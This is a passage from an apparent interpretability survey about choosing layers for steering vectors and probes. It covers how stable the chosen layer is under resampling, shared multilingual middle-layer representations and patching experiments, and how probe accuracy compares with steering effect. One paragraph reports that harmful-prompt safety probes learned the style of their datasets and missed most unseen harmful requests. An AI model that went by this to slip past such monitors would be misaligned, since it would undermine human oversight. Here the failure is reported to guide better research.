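Le and Le also steered at every layer to find which worked best. After rewording, the selected layer was further from the best one in 86 combinations and closer in 25. For Llama-3.2-3B, the selected layer was always within two layers of the best on the original prompts, but its median distance was eight layers on the reworded ones. Considering several layers did not reliably help, because in 25 combinations the top three layers before and after rewording did not overlap.

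The rewordings were adversarial (an algorithm searched for wordings on which steering failed), so ordinary paraphrases would probably cause smaller shifts. Le and Le don't report how far the chosen layer moves when the selector is given a different random sample of the original questions, so some of the movement may be sampling noise.

A flat score profile would explain much of the movement in the chosen layer. If ten layers have almost the same score, a tiny change in the scores can shift the maximum to a distant layer. With probe weights on the conscientiousness questions, the smallest model's profile changed relatively little (2.65 on the study's distance measure), yet the chosen layer moved by 21. In the largest model, one profile changed by 10.63 and the chosen layer did not move.

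*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) located the layer where a rank measure of the hidden states is lowest. Shortening the instructions, lengthening them or reordering the answer options did not change that layer in Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B, on four question sets with up to 120 examples each. The measure's profiles across layers before and after these edits correlated at more than 0.998. This result is reassuring for a score with a pronounced minimum, but the study tested fixed edits rather than free paraphrases, and its score, unlike a clustering diagnostic, does not compare groups.

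Steering vectors at a given layer seem more stable than the choice of layer. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from 150 contrast pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs for most data sets. *CircuitSteer* (2026) redrew its contrast examples and got vectors with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 on two tasks. A researcher who checks only whether the vector is reproducible could easily miss instability in the choice of layer.

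A shift of a few layers may also be harmless. *DimSteer* (2026), a tool for steering writing style, tested six layers of Qwen3.5-4B on four prompts and found that no layer was best for every prompt and style. Layers 18 to 24 all worked fairly well, so it settled on layer 21. In that model, moving from layer 19 to layer 23 would matter much less than moving from layer 19 to layer 12.

### How many inputs a stable score needs

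*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* measured how CKA settles as the sample grows, using 1 to 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Linear CKA between image models was stable from 10,000 images. A local version of CKA replaces the dot product with

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to zero unless x and y are near each other, so a small σ restricts the comparison to close neighbours. With σ = 0.2, this version needed 30,000 images. Even then, across 500 redrawn samples and six models, it varied slightly more than linear CKA did with 10,000.

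Even with more images of the same kind, the result may not hold for other kinds. The study compared 64 image models on 23 data sets, and how similar two models were often depended on the data set, especially when their average similarity was middling. Some models trained on labelled categories were very similar on pictures of pets but much less so on ImageNet. A CKA curve from a thousand cooking questions could likewise be very precise but wrong for legal questions.

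Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, ran a similar analysis of 15 descriptors of text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. Average pairwise distances settled quickly as texts were added. Effective rank, an entropy-based measure of effective dimension, began to settle only after 10,000 texts, and one descriptor kept growing with the sample. They used 20,000 texts for the silhouette but computed it on clusters found by an algorithm, so that figure does not apply directly to labelled prompts.

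They also found that one estimate of intrinsic dimension varied mostly between data sets, while a measure of how evenly the variance is spread varied mostly between models. Some descriptors therefore depend more on the texts than on the network.

A few hundred translated prompts are far short of these sample sizes. But choosing a layer is easier than estimating a score, because every layer receives the same prompts and much of the sampling error is shared. Suppose the scores of two layers each have a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompt sets, with a correlation of 0.9. Their difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.022. Separate error bars for each layer don't show this correlation, so they can make a layer that is consistently best look uncertain.

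### Permuted labels and bootstrapped scores

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in two framings, one asking for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones, and looked for layers where the framings produced different hidden states. Using 50 examples, they selected every layer that reached 80 per cent of the maximum separation score, which gave layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B. They ran two useful checks on this choice of layers.

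In one check, the framing labels were shuffled ten times and the scores recomputed. Separation stayed low at every layer with the shuffled labels, whereas the true labels produced a clear peak in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the scoring procedure did not create the peak. It does not show which layer within the peak is best, because all of them may easily beat shuffled labels.

The other check was a bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the existing one with replacement. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 examples for the Qwen model, resampled them 500 times and recomputed two versions of the score:

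| Direction used for the score | Top layer (mean score) | Runner-up (mean score) | Width of 95% interval for the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19 (0.898) | 16 (0.891) | 0.142 |
| Difference in means | 12 (0.730) | 14 (0.716) | 0.205 |

The results supported the choice of region well, with all ten of the highest layers on one score and nine of the ten on the other between layers 11 and 20. But the top layers on the two scores are seven positions apart, and the published intervals don't show how often each layer came first. The bootstrap also measures the variation expected with 1,000 examples, while the original choice used 50, for which random error would be about four and a half times as large.

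Picking the best of many layers inflates the result, because the top score is partly due to chance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured this bias by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer. With shuffled labels, the best layer's probe still beat the strongest baseline by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 1.3 points at the 95th percentile. A margin of about one point on the real labels could therefore come from the search alone.

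*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoided the bias by choosing the layer on two thirds of the words and measuring accuracy on the remaining third. Taking the peak had overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 relative to this method, depending on the task. The choice of layer can be unstable even when the bias is this small. When several layers are almost equally good, picking the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly, and the best-scoring one can change from sample to sample.

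Researchers also need to choose the right unit to resample. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, had 2,560 validation responses per model, but they came from only 16 scenarios in 11 families, so it resampled whole families. For one choice of layer, all the responses had the same label in 3,491 of 10,000 resamples, which left the accuracy measure undefined. The paper states that its intervals for each layer do not account for the selection of the best layer.

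### Bootstrapping the chosen layer

To find out how stable a choice is, a researcher has to repeat the choice itself in every resample:

1. Draw a new set of questions, keeping all the translations of each question together.
2. Compute the selection score at every layer on this same set, and record the layer with the highest score.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and count how often each layer wins.

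If layer 15 scores highest in 90 per cent of the resamples, the choice is stable for prompts of this kind. If the highest score is spread over layers 12 to 19, the researcher can try the intervention at those eight layers instead of at all of them. Recording how far layer 15 falls below the top layer in the other resamples also helps, since a small gap is not a serious failure.

This recipe needs one change for the silhouette, because an ordinary bootstrap draws with replacement and some questions appear twice. If the two copies count as separate groups, each prompt has an exact duplicate in another group. With M languages, b is then at most a(M − 1)/M, and the silhouette is at most −1/M. This affects about 63 per cent of the drawn questions in a large set. Merging the copies into one group instead inflates the silhouette, because the zero distances between duplicates reduce a.

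A simple solution is to draw half the questions without replacement each time. The average of a half-sample varies about as much as the average of a fresh full-size sample, so the spread should be roughly right for the silhouette too. Calculating every s(i) once on the full set and resampling those values would be faster, but it would miss the effect of adding or removing a question such as C. Duplicates cause a similar problem in RSA, because their zero dissimilarities match in both tables and inflate the correlation.

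If translations are missing, a question may be left with a single prompt, which scores 0. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend averaging by group when groups are unequal, but this can give these small groups too much influence. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) also points out this drawback.

When prompts combine several factors, each factor needs resampling. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) had 6,000 answers from combining 20 secret words with a shared set of prompts. It resampled the words with all their answers, then resampled words and prompts together, keeping every combination of the sampled items. It reported the share of resamples in which each comparison between methods had the same result. For translated prompts, the factors are questions and languages. With only about ten languages, leaving out one language or one language family at a time is more informative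 than a bootstrap, and would show whether a result depends on Spanish and Portuguese.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered an 80-layer model at three layers instead of one, because a single "lucky spike" in accuracy could determine the top layer. This is a sensible precaution, but the only way to tell whether three layers are enough is to resample the prompts and count how often each layer ranks first.

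A bootstrap cannot show how the result would change with kinds of prompts that are missing from the original set. Testing that requires new questions to cover other topics and new paraphrases or translations to cover other wordings. *LASA* includes a check with three translators, which varies the wording but not the questions.

### Choices that act like sampling

Each prompt also has to be reduced to a single vector before any score can be computed, and the way this is done can change the result as much as new prompts would. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared three methods: taking the last token's hidden state, averaging over tokens, and taking the maximum of each dimension over tokens. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the last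 token was best with 100 labelled examples, but a learned weighting of the last few positions was better with 10,000. When Hundia and colleagues chose steering layers by d′, the last token gave the least reliable choices.

Averaging over tokens can hide differences between layers when a few tokens dominate. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) used CKA to decide which layers of a model to merge. In Mistral-7B, 5 per cent of token positions accounted for 68 per cent of the variance across positions, compared with 14 to 16 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing all tokens led to better merges in Mistral, while averaging first led to better ones in the other two models. The paper attributes this difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. Only one model in the comparison uses it, so other differences could also be responsible.

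When prompts are translated, their hidden states at the last token can differ by language simply because the prompts end in different tokens. An English question may end in a question mark, a Chinese one in a different character and a Thai one in an ordinary word. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) cut all its texts to end in the same full stop, and repeated another part of its analysis at the third token from the end. Appending the same closing instruction, in one language, to every prompt would also make the endings match, but it would add shared content.

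Prompt length can make some layers score better than others. Tokenisers often split the same question into many more tokens in one language than in another, and *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that length information was strongest in the attention output of the second layer, weakened through later layers during generation and increased again in the last. A length confound would therefore distort the scores of the early and late layers more than those of the middle layers, which could make the middle layers look less dependent on surface form. Gao and colleagues padded their instructions to equal length so that the token they measured always had the same position. For translations, a researcher can recompute the scores on questions whose token counts are similar in every language.

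The prompt set itself needs a control for shared words. For example, a question about how far Nairobi is from Mombasa could be paired with one about which of the two cities is larger, which keeps the names but changes the meaning. A layer that mainly represents names will place the two questions close together in every language. Such pairs lower b just as question C did, so every question needs such a partner, and the researcher should report the scores with and without the partners.

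Adding more prompts doesn't remove any of these effects, because every new prompt uses the same token choice and has the same confounds. The only way to measure them is to rerun the selection under each reasonable alternative and record which layer is selected each time.

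## Observation and patching: do middle layers represent meaning apart from language?

A choice of layer can be stable across prompt sets and still be based on a wrong idea of what that layer represents. For translated prompts, the usual idea is that a language model works in three stages. Early layers convert the words of a particular language into a representation shared by all languages, middle layers work with that representation, and late layers convert the result back into a particular language. If this is right, the middle layers are the natural place for an intervention meant to work in every language. The LASA rule is based on this assumption.

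### How similar translations are

Much of the current work goes back to Wendler and colleagues, who in 2024 gave Llama 2 simple word tasks in languages other than English. They applied the logit lens to the intermediate layers and found hidden states that were closer to English words than to words in the output language.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended this to ordinary text. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer, and computed

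excess similarity = mean cosine of translation pairs − mean cosine of unrelated pairs

The excess was largest in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, a model whose training data has no dominant language.

They then gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages and used the logit lens to compare the next Chinese token with its English translation. Neither was readable in the early layers. From layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the English token was more probable, although both the input and the correct output were Chinese. Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, did the reverse with English text, while BLOOM had no clear language in its middle layers.

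In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the middle stage in the shape of the whole cloud of hidden states. In five 32-layer models, they estimated intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe the points in a small neighbourhood. In four of the models, intrinsic dimension rose to a peak that started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peaks were much smaller when the words were in random order.

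Within the peak, probes became worse at predicting a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word. Probes for scrambled word order and for words that made no sense in context reached roughly their best accuracy there and mostly kept it in later layers. Abstract information therefore becomes readable at the peak but can be read about as well later. Cheng and colleagues did not compare languages, so their result supports a change from wording to meaning but not a shared representation across languages.

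Valeriani and colleagues had earlier placed the crucial information about meaning in the valley after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to method, because the earlier study averaged over tokens and classified by nearest neighbours, whereas theirs used the last token and trained probes. Two reasonable ways of measuring geometry can therefore lead researchers to different layers.

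### Language stays readable throughout

Martins and Dunn (2026) conclude in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that these features are "everywhere". They averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B over the tokens of each of 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of 16, about 99 per cent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A linear classifier for 200 languages did almost equally well at every layer, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.88 and 0.91.

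They conclude that language is the main factor organising the space even in the middle layers. The second part of the evidence shows only that language is readable, and the first part doesn't show much more. Comparing a sentence with language averages works like the linear classifier in the two-cloud example, which can be nearly perfect even when group membership barely affects the distances between points. In 2,048 dimensions with evenly spread variation, an offset large enough to tell two languages apart 99 per cent of the time would give a language silhouette of only about 0.003.

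These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues because each measure largely removes what the other detects. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated pairs removes most of any constant difference between two languages, and averaging thousands of sentences removes their content. In the four-point example with Swahili at distance 10, the question and the language were both perfectly readable.

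The claim that middle layers represent meaning apart from language therefore has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that these layers contain no information about language, is false for Llama 3.2 1B, and the probes of Holmström and colleagues are evidence against it in larger models. The weak version is that these layers arrange questions in much the same way in every language, while also containing information that identifies the language. This is enough for a steering vector derived from English to work in Swahili, provided the later layers use that arrangement.

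### Moving a concept without its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether they do. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five examples of word translation, followed by a word to translate. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. In the first experiment, they saved the last token's hidden state from the book prompt and copied it into the lemon prompt at the same layer. The answer depended on the layer:

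| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying a state from layers 12 to 16 changed the language of the answer without changing the concept. From layer 17 onward, copying the state transferred both, so this experiment alone doesn't show that a concept can be transferred without its language.

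In the second experiment, Dumas and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated, replacing those of "lemon" with those of "book" at a chosen layer and all later layers. When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". The answer combined the concept from a prompt about German and Italian with the output language of the prompt that received the replacement states.

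In the patching experiment, the later layers received the state for a German word in a prompt translating from French, and they produced the right Chinese word. They must have used something in that state that identifies the concept, and they could combine it with an instruction about language from elsewhere. A cluster plot can't show this, because even if the German and French words for "book" lie close together, the later layers may depend on some small difference between them instead.

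One alternative survives this argument. The model might store "book in German" as a single unit and have a separate German-to-Chinese route for translating it. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the states for one concept across five input languages. If concept and language are separate parts of the state, so that

state = concept + language

then the average still contains the whole concept, plus a blend of the languages. If each state is an indivisible unit, the average is a mixture of five different things, which should make translation harder. The averaged states made the correct answer more likely than a single state did. Averaging over different example words with the languages held fixed brought no such improvement, so the benefit did not come simply from averaging away noise in the prompts. The result held in six further models, including one with 70 billion parameters.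 Models could also write a definition of a concept from its averaged state, about as well as when they received the word itself.

This is strong evidence that the models represent simple concepts in a form that several languages share. It doesn't entirely rule out language-specific units, because an average of five vectors still contains a fifth of each one. Dumas and colleagues also note that they tested only simple concepts and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods).

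The experiments are much less informative about which layer to choose. At the last token, a copied state carried the concept only from about layer 17 onward, but at the word itself the replacement had to begin by layer 15. The concept reaches the last token over several layers, so the layer where it is found depends on which token the experimenter examines. A layer chosen from last-token states may therefore be a poor choice for an intervention on every token. The order in which the concept and the language appear also depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the concept entering before the language in factual recall.

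### From single words to sentences

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, patched whole-sentence translations. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction (such as Hindi to English) and badly in another (such as Kashmiri to English). They copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good run on a different sentence. If both states help equally, they must supply something general, such as the output language. If only the matching state helps, it supplies content.

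In Gemma 3 4B, patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. At layer 16, patching switched many outputs to English when the good run's target was English. The matching and non-matching states both improved the score against the English reference translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. Adding a difference-in-means vector did just as well, so the gain at this layer came from a general push toward English. The matching state did better than the non-matching one only at layer 17. When both runs had the same target language, the matching state raised the score by 1.8 points at that layer, while the non-matching state lowered it by 2.4.

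Switching to a specific language other than English mostly required a later layer, and it often failed. The switch succeeded in 44 per cent of outputs for Khmer and Chinese but only 12 per cent for Norwegian and Swedish. The same order appeared in two other models, though at different depths:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
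| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The table lists the layer where each effect begins. In Llama, the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13, so the single number makes it look more sudden than it was.

These experiments confirm that sentence content affects the output from the middle layers onward, but they provide less evidence than the word experiments about whether that content is independent of language. When both runs have the same target language, the copied state comes from a run that was about to write the translation the other run needed, so it could contain the first words of that translation. Multiple-choice questions about a text have a similar problem. The matching state raised Gemma's accuracy from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, but the answer was a letter from A to D, which is the same in every language.

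Qian and Scherrer also found that neat structure in a layer doesn't guarantee that intervening there will change the output. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. At layers 24 and 25, the top 50 directions captured more than 90 per cent of the difference between closely related languages, yet changing them did not switch the output language. Around layers 15 and 16, where patching did switch outputs to English, the top 50 captured only about half of the relevant difference. They caution that a failed intervention at the last token doesn't rule out an effect at other tokens.

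Evidence from grammar also gives some support for sharing across languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested interventions across fifteen languages in four models and found common mechanisms for each grammatical phenomenon. Sharing was stronger between languages with similar structures, so a result for Spanish and Portuguese may not hold for Spanish and Korean.

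### Rival explanations of a middle-layer cluster

Patching single words avoids many of the confounds in a cluster of translated questions. The model has to produce the right word, and a state that carried only the general topic would not be enough. A cluster plot or a silhouette score has no such safeguard, and at least five things other than language-neutral meaning could bring translations together:

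| Explanation | Why translations would cluster | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic words | A question about aspirin contains a word for aspirin in every language | Rearrange the same words to change the meaning, as in "the nurse called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the nurse" |
| Names and numerals | They often look the same in every language | Give different questions the same names and numbers |
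| Length | Long questions stay long | Compare only questions of similar token count within each language |
| Translationese | Translators carry over phrasing and word order from the original | Use texts that people wrote independently in each language |
| English as a hidden common code | The model converts every language to something like English | Test distinctions that other languages share but English lacks |

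The first two controls test whether the correct translation is closer than a wrong one with the same words or names. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test, using formal descriptions of the meaning of English sentences instead of translations. They swapped the two names in each description so that the giver became the receiver. Across 2,233 sentences, the correct description was closer on average in most of their models, but BLOOM did little better than chance. Since translations were also similar in BLOOM, part of that similarity may have come from matching words rather than sentence meanings.

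Arithmetic provides another check on whether shared words explain the similarity. Wu and colleagues found that the representation of "5+3" was closer to that of "two plus six" than to those of expressions with a different value, even though the two share no numbers.

Length is a less likely explanation in the middle layers than in the early ones, because Cheng and colleagues' length probes lost accuracy in the middle layers. But a weak length signal can still affect a silhouette score if the questions differ little in other ways. Translationese is harder to dismiss, because a prompt set made by translating English questions will have English phrasing in every language. A layer could then appear to group prompts by meaning when it partly groups them by sentence pattern.

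The fifth explanation is the hardest to separate from shared meaning. The English words that the logit lens finds in the middle layers support it, and so does the early switch to English in Qian and Scherrer's patches. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also found that, in R1-Qwen-32B, hidden states for languages with more training data were more similar to the English ones. But the same pattern would appear if well-trained languages all lay close to a neutral centre. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether those languages are closer to English than to one another.

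Other results suggest that the common code isn't simply English. Baichuan-2's middle layers favoured Chinese, and BLOOM's representations of translations were similar but not clearly tied to any language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar readout to a model given sound clips and English prompts. In the middle layers, 52.6 per cent of the leading words were English and 38.5 per cent were Chinese. The logit lens also expresses every state as a token from the vocabulary, so a neutral concept nearest to an English word will look English.

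The averaging experiment doesn't settle this, because all five languages could share an English component. A better test would use the French verbs "savoir" and "connaître", which German distinguishes as "wissen" and "kennen" but English translates as "to know". If patching each French verb into a prompt that translates into German produces the matching German verb, the shared representation must hold more than the English word. An English-like code would not rule out intervening at a layer, but interventions built in English would probably work less well in languages that the model converts poorly into that code.

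### Clusters and probes that followed something else

Safety research has a clear example of a confound. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, mostly using the last token's state at the last layer. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but they flagged only 0 to 30.5 per cent of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests they had not seen.

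To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content and kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified these prompts as harmless only 8 to 37 per cent of the time. When the researchers also rephrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had largely learned the style of the harmful collection. A simple classifier that only counted words was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original collections, a sign that high accuracy there did not require recognising harmful meaning.

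Probes on middle-layer states generalized about as poorly as probes on the last layer. They scored at least 99.6 per cent on familiar datasets but only 32 to 46 per cent on an unfamiliar harmful one. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues consider this weakness inherent to probing, but the experiment does not establish that. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so style predicted the label. Training on pairs such as the bomb and bread questions might have produced a better probe. The result is still a serious warning against comparing silhouettes or probe accuracies on two collections and assuming that the best layer represents harm.

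Clusters can also be systematic without matching the categories a researcher has in mind. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b at layer 15 while it reasoned about moves in a grid. They sorted the sentences of its reasoning into 12 clusters and compared these with labels for what each sentence did, such as describing the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical groupings).

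Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. Twelve equal clusters that fitted perfectly inside four equal categories would score only about 0.72, and gpt-oss-20b made some mistakes when it assigned the labels. Even so, 0.131 is low, and Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number instead of naming them after the labels. Some clusters became much more common after the model had settled on a move, so they followed something in its reasoning. Another algorithm found tighter, more clearly separated clusters, but it left 77.1 per cent of the sentences unassigned.

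In an older speech study, the silhouette score pointed to the wrong layer. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2020) clustered an 11-layer network's average responses to different speech sounds. The silhouette score was highest at layer 9, where the clusters were large and did not correspond to categories of sounds. The score fell at layer 10, probably because layers 10 and 11 have many more neurons, but meaningful categories first appeared there. Krug and Stober concluded that the scores could show that deeper layers represented sounds better than letters, but could not identify the exact layer where the categories emerged. Differences in effective dimension between a transformer's layers could cause the same kind of error.

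### A region, but not a layer

Several of the studies used Llama 3 8B or its close successor Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers, so some of their results can be compared.

| What the researchers measured | Layers |
|---|---|
| High intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | about 7 to 20 |
| English continuation more readable than the Chinese one (Wu and colleagues) | 17 to 31 |
| Patched last-token state carries content (Qian and Scherrer) | from 14 |
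| Patched last-token state carries a specific target language (Qian and Scherrer) | from 24 |

Probes, patching and the similarity between translations all provide good evidence for a broad middle region, and the patching results hold across model sizes and developers. In Qian and Scherrer's three models, the stretch between where content arrives and where a specific language is selected starts at 44 to 59 per cent of the depth and ends at 71 to 88 per cent. Wu and colleagues also showed that the region can be used to control a model's output. While Llama 3 was generating Spanish or Chinese, they added the difference between the hidden states for the English words "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer. This changed the sentiment about as well as using words in the text's own language.

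The evidence for any exact layer is weak. The ranges in the table overlap only partly, and each depends on the token, the task and the measure. An onset is the layer where a piece of information starts to have an effect at one position, but an intervention may work best at a different layer. *LASA* reports a silhouette curve that peaks in the same region, which fits the three-stage picture, but a peak four layers earlier or later would fit it too. A researcher can reasonably use these findings to start a sweep in the middle third of the network, but they give little reason to skip the sweep.

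## Intervention experiments: does the most readable layer steer best?

To test whether the most readable layer is also the best one to steer, researchers can rank the layers by probe accuracy and by the measured effect of steering, then compare the rankings. The direct comparisons below use probes, not silhouette scores. The two rankings agree in some settings but not in others, and the layer with the highest probe accuracy can be one of the worst to steer.

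### Why a network may ignore a readable label

Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared probes trained on real labels with probes trained on random labels, or control tasks, to guard against probes that only memorise. A label that passes this test is easy to find in the hidden states, but the network may still not use it.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly by removing the property, a method they called amnesic probing. The experimenter trains a linear probe and deletes the direction w (scaled to length 1) that the probe relies on,

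h′ = h − (w·h)w

then repeats this with fresh probes until none can find the label. If the network's predictions get worse, and by more than after deleting equally many random directions, the network probably used the property. Elazar and colleagues found that the accuracy of a probe did not correlate with how much the removal hurt predictions. The test is not conclusive either, because the deleted directions may also carry other properties that correlate with the label.

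For steering, the later layers also have to respond to the particular vector. To a first approximation, adding αv at a layer changes an output score y by

Δy ≈ α g·v

where g is the gradient of y with respect to the hidden state at that layer. Probe accuracy depends on how the hidden states are arranged, while g depends on what the later layers do with them. A layer can therefore have an excellent probe and a g·v near zero, as Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found in Gemma-2-2B, where a probe exceeded 93 per cent at every layer while early steering did nothing.

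A probe's reading after steering is no substitute for measuring the output. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, choose the steering strength for each prompt by

α = (target score − current score) / ‖w‖

where the scores are the probe's own and w is its weight vector. Steering then reached the target in 100 per cent of cases on four data sets, whether it pushed toward the concept or away from it. The formula guarantees this result whatever the model goes on to write. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee good output, so they also had a language model judge 300 steered responses to neutral film prompts. Among the valid responses, their vectors produced stronger sentiment than a rival method's at similar quality, which is much better evidence of steering.

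### Emotion steering in three multimodal models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering layer by layer in three models that accept text, sound and images. The 375 inputs expressed anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness, with 25 examples of each emotion in each medium. At every layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over tokens, whitened them and trained a linear probe. Assigning each input to the nearest group mean identified the right emotion only 24 to 40 per cent of the time on the raw hidden states, against 20 per cent by chance, and more than 90 per cent of the time after whitening.

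To steer, they took the difference in means between emotional and neutral inputs and removed its components along the two directions of greatest variance. They scaled the result to 12 per cent of the length of the hidden state it was added to, which keeps the size of the push comparable across layers. A separate classifier then rated the emotion of the generated text, and the effect was the change in its probability for the target emotion. The best layers for probing and steering were far apart in every model:

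| Model | Layers | Best probe layer | Best steering layer | Distance | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

The headline result is that steering in the middle-to-late layers of the Qwen model was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probe layer. It comes from these measurements on 30 prompts:

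| Layers steered | Increase in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold figure is 0.549, from steering at four layers, divided by 0.021, from steering at one. When both sides use a single layer, the ratio is about 7. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from steering at four layers instead of one.

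Even the 7-fold figure is unreliable, because both single-layer intervals include zero. The difference between layers 18 and 27 is 0.13, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two measurements are independent. Subtracting the random-direction results first would raise the 26-fold ratio to more than 300. A ratio with a denominator this close to zero can take almost any value, so none of these ratios measures the gap well.

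The sweep of all 28 layers is better evidence. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts, using three emotions, two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds at each layer. Joy increased most at layer 18 (by 0.194), anger at layer 17 (by 0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (by 0.040). Steering at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27 had almost no effect. Steering this model at its best probe layer would therefore have had very little effect.

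However, that layer is also the last one in the network, where few people would steer anyway. The probe score is also unusual, because it averages the accuracy on text of two probes, one trained on sound and the other on images. These probes were right only about 56 per cent of the time. Layer 27 is where emotion looks most alike across media, and a probe both trained and tested on text might well have been most accurate at a different layer. The study shows that this particular score was highest at a bad layer for steering, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary probe accuracy.

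Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count a result as a dissociation if the correlation between the two curves was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met the distance criterion, but none met the correlation criterion. The correlations were positive, so layers with better probes did tend to steer better. Using the probe to discard the worst half of the layers would have helped somewhat, but relying on its single best layer would have worked badly. The distance between peaks is also less reliable than the correlation, since noise can move either peak. In Le and Le's experiments, rewording the prompts typically moved the selected layer by about four layers, close to the five required here.

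MiniCPM provides little evidence here. When Wang and colleagues steered it toward joy at four layers together, the effect was 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. If steering hardly works in a model, its "best steering layer" may only be the highest point of a noisy curve. Phi-4 showed a clear effect of 0.415, so the comparison effectively depends on two models.

The evidence also comes mostly from one emotion, joy. GPT-5.5's judgments of steered texts from 150 prompts confirmed an increase in joy of 0.246 (interval 0.211 to 0.283), but showed increases of only about 0.02 for sadness and anger.

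Wang and colleagues describe the zone where steering works as an architectural invariant, because the best steering layers all lie between 48 and 74 per cent of the depth. Three layers picked at random would be at least that close together about 17 per cent of the time. The zone is a reasonable place to begin a sweep and roughly agrees with the patching results, but in the Qwen model it still leaves eight candidate layers.

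### Readable, but early enough to change the output

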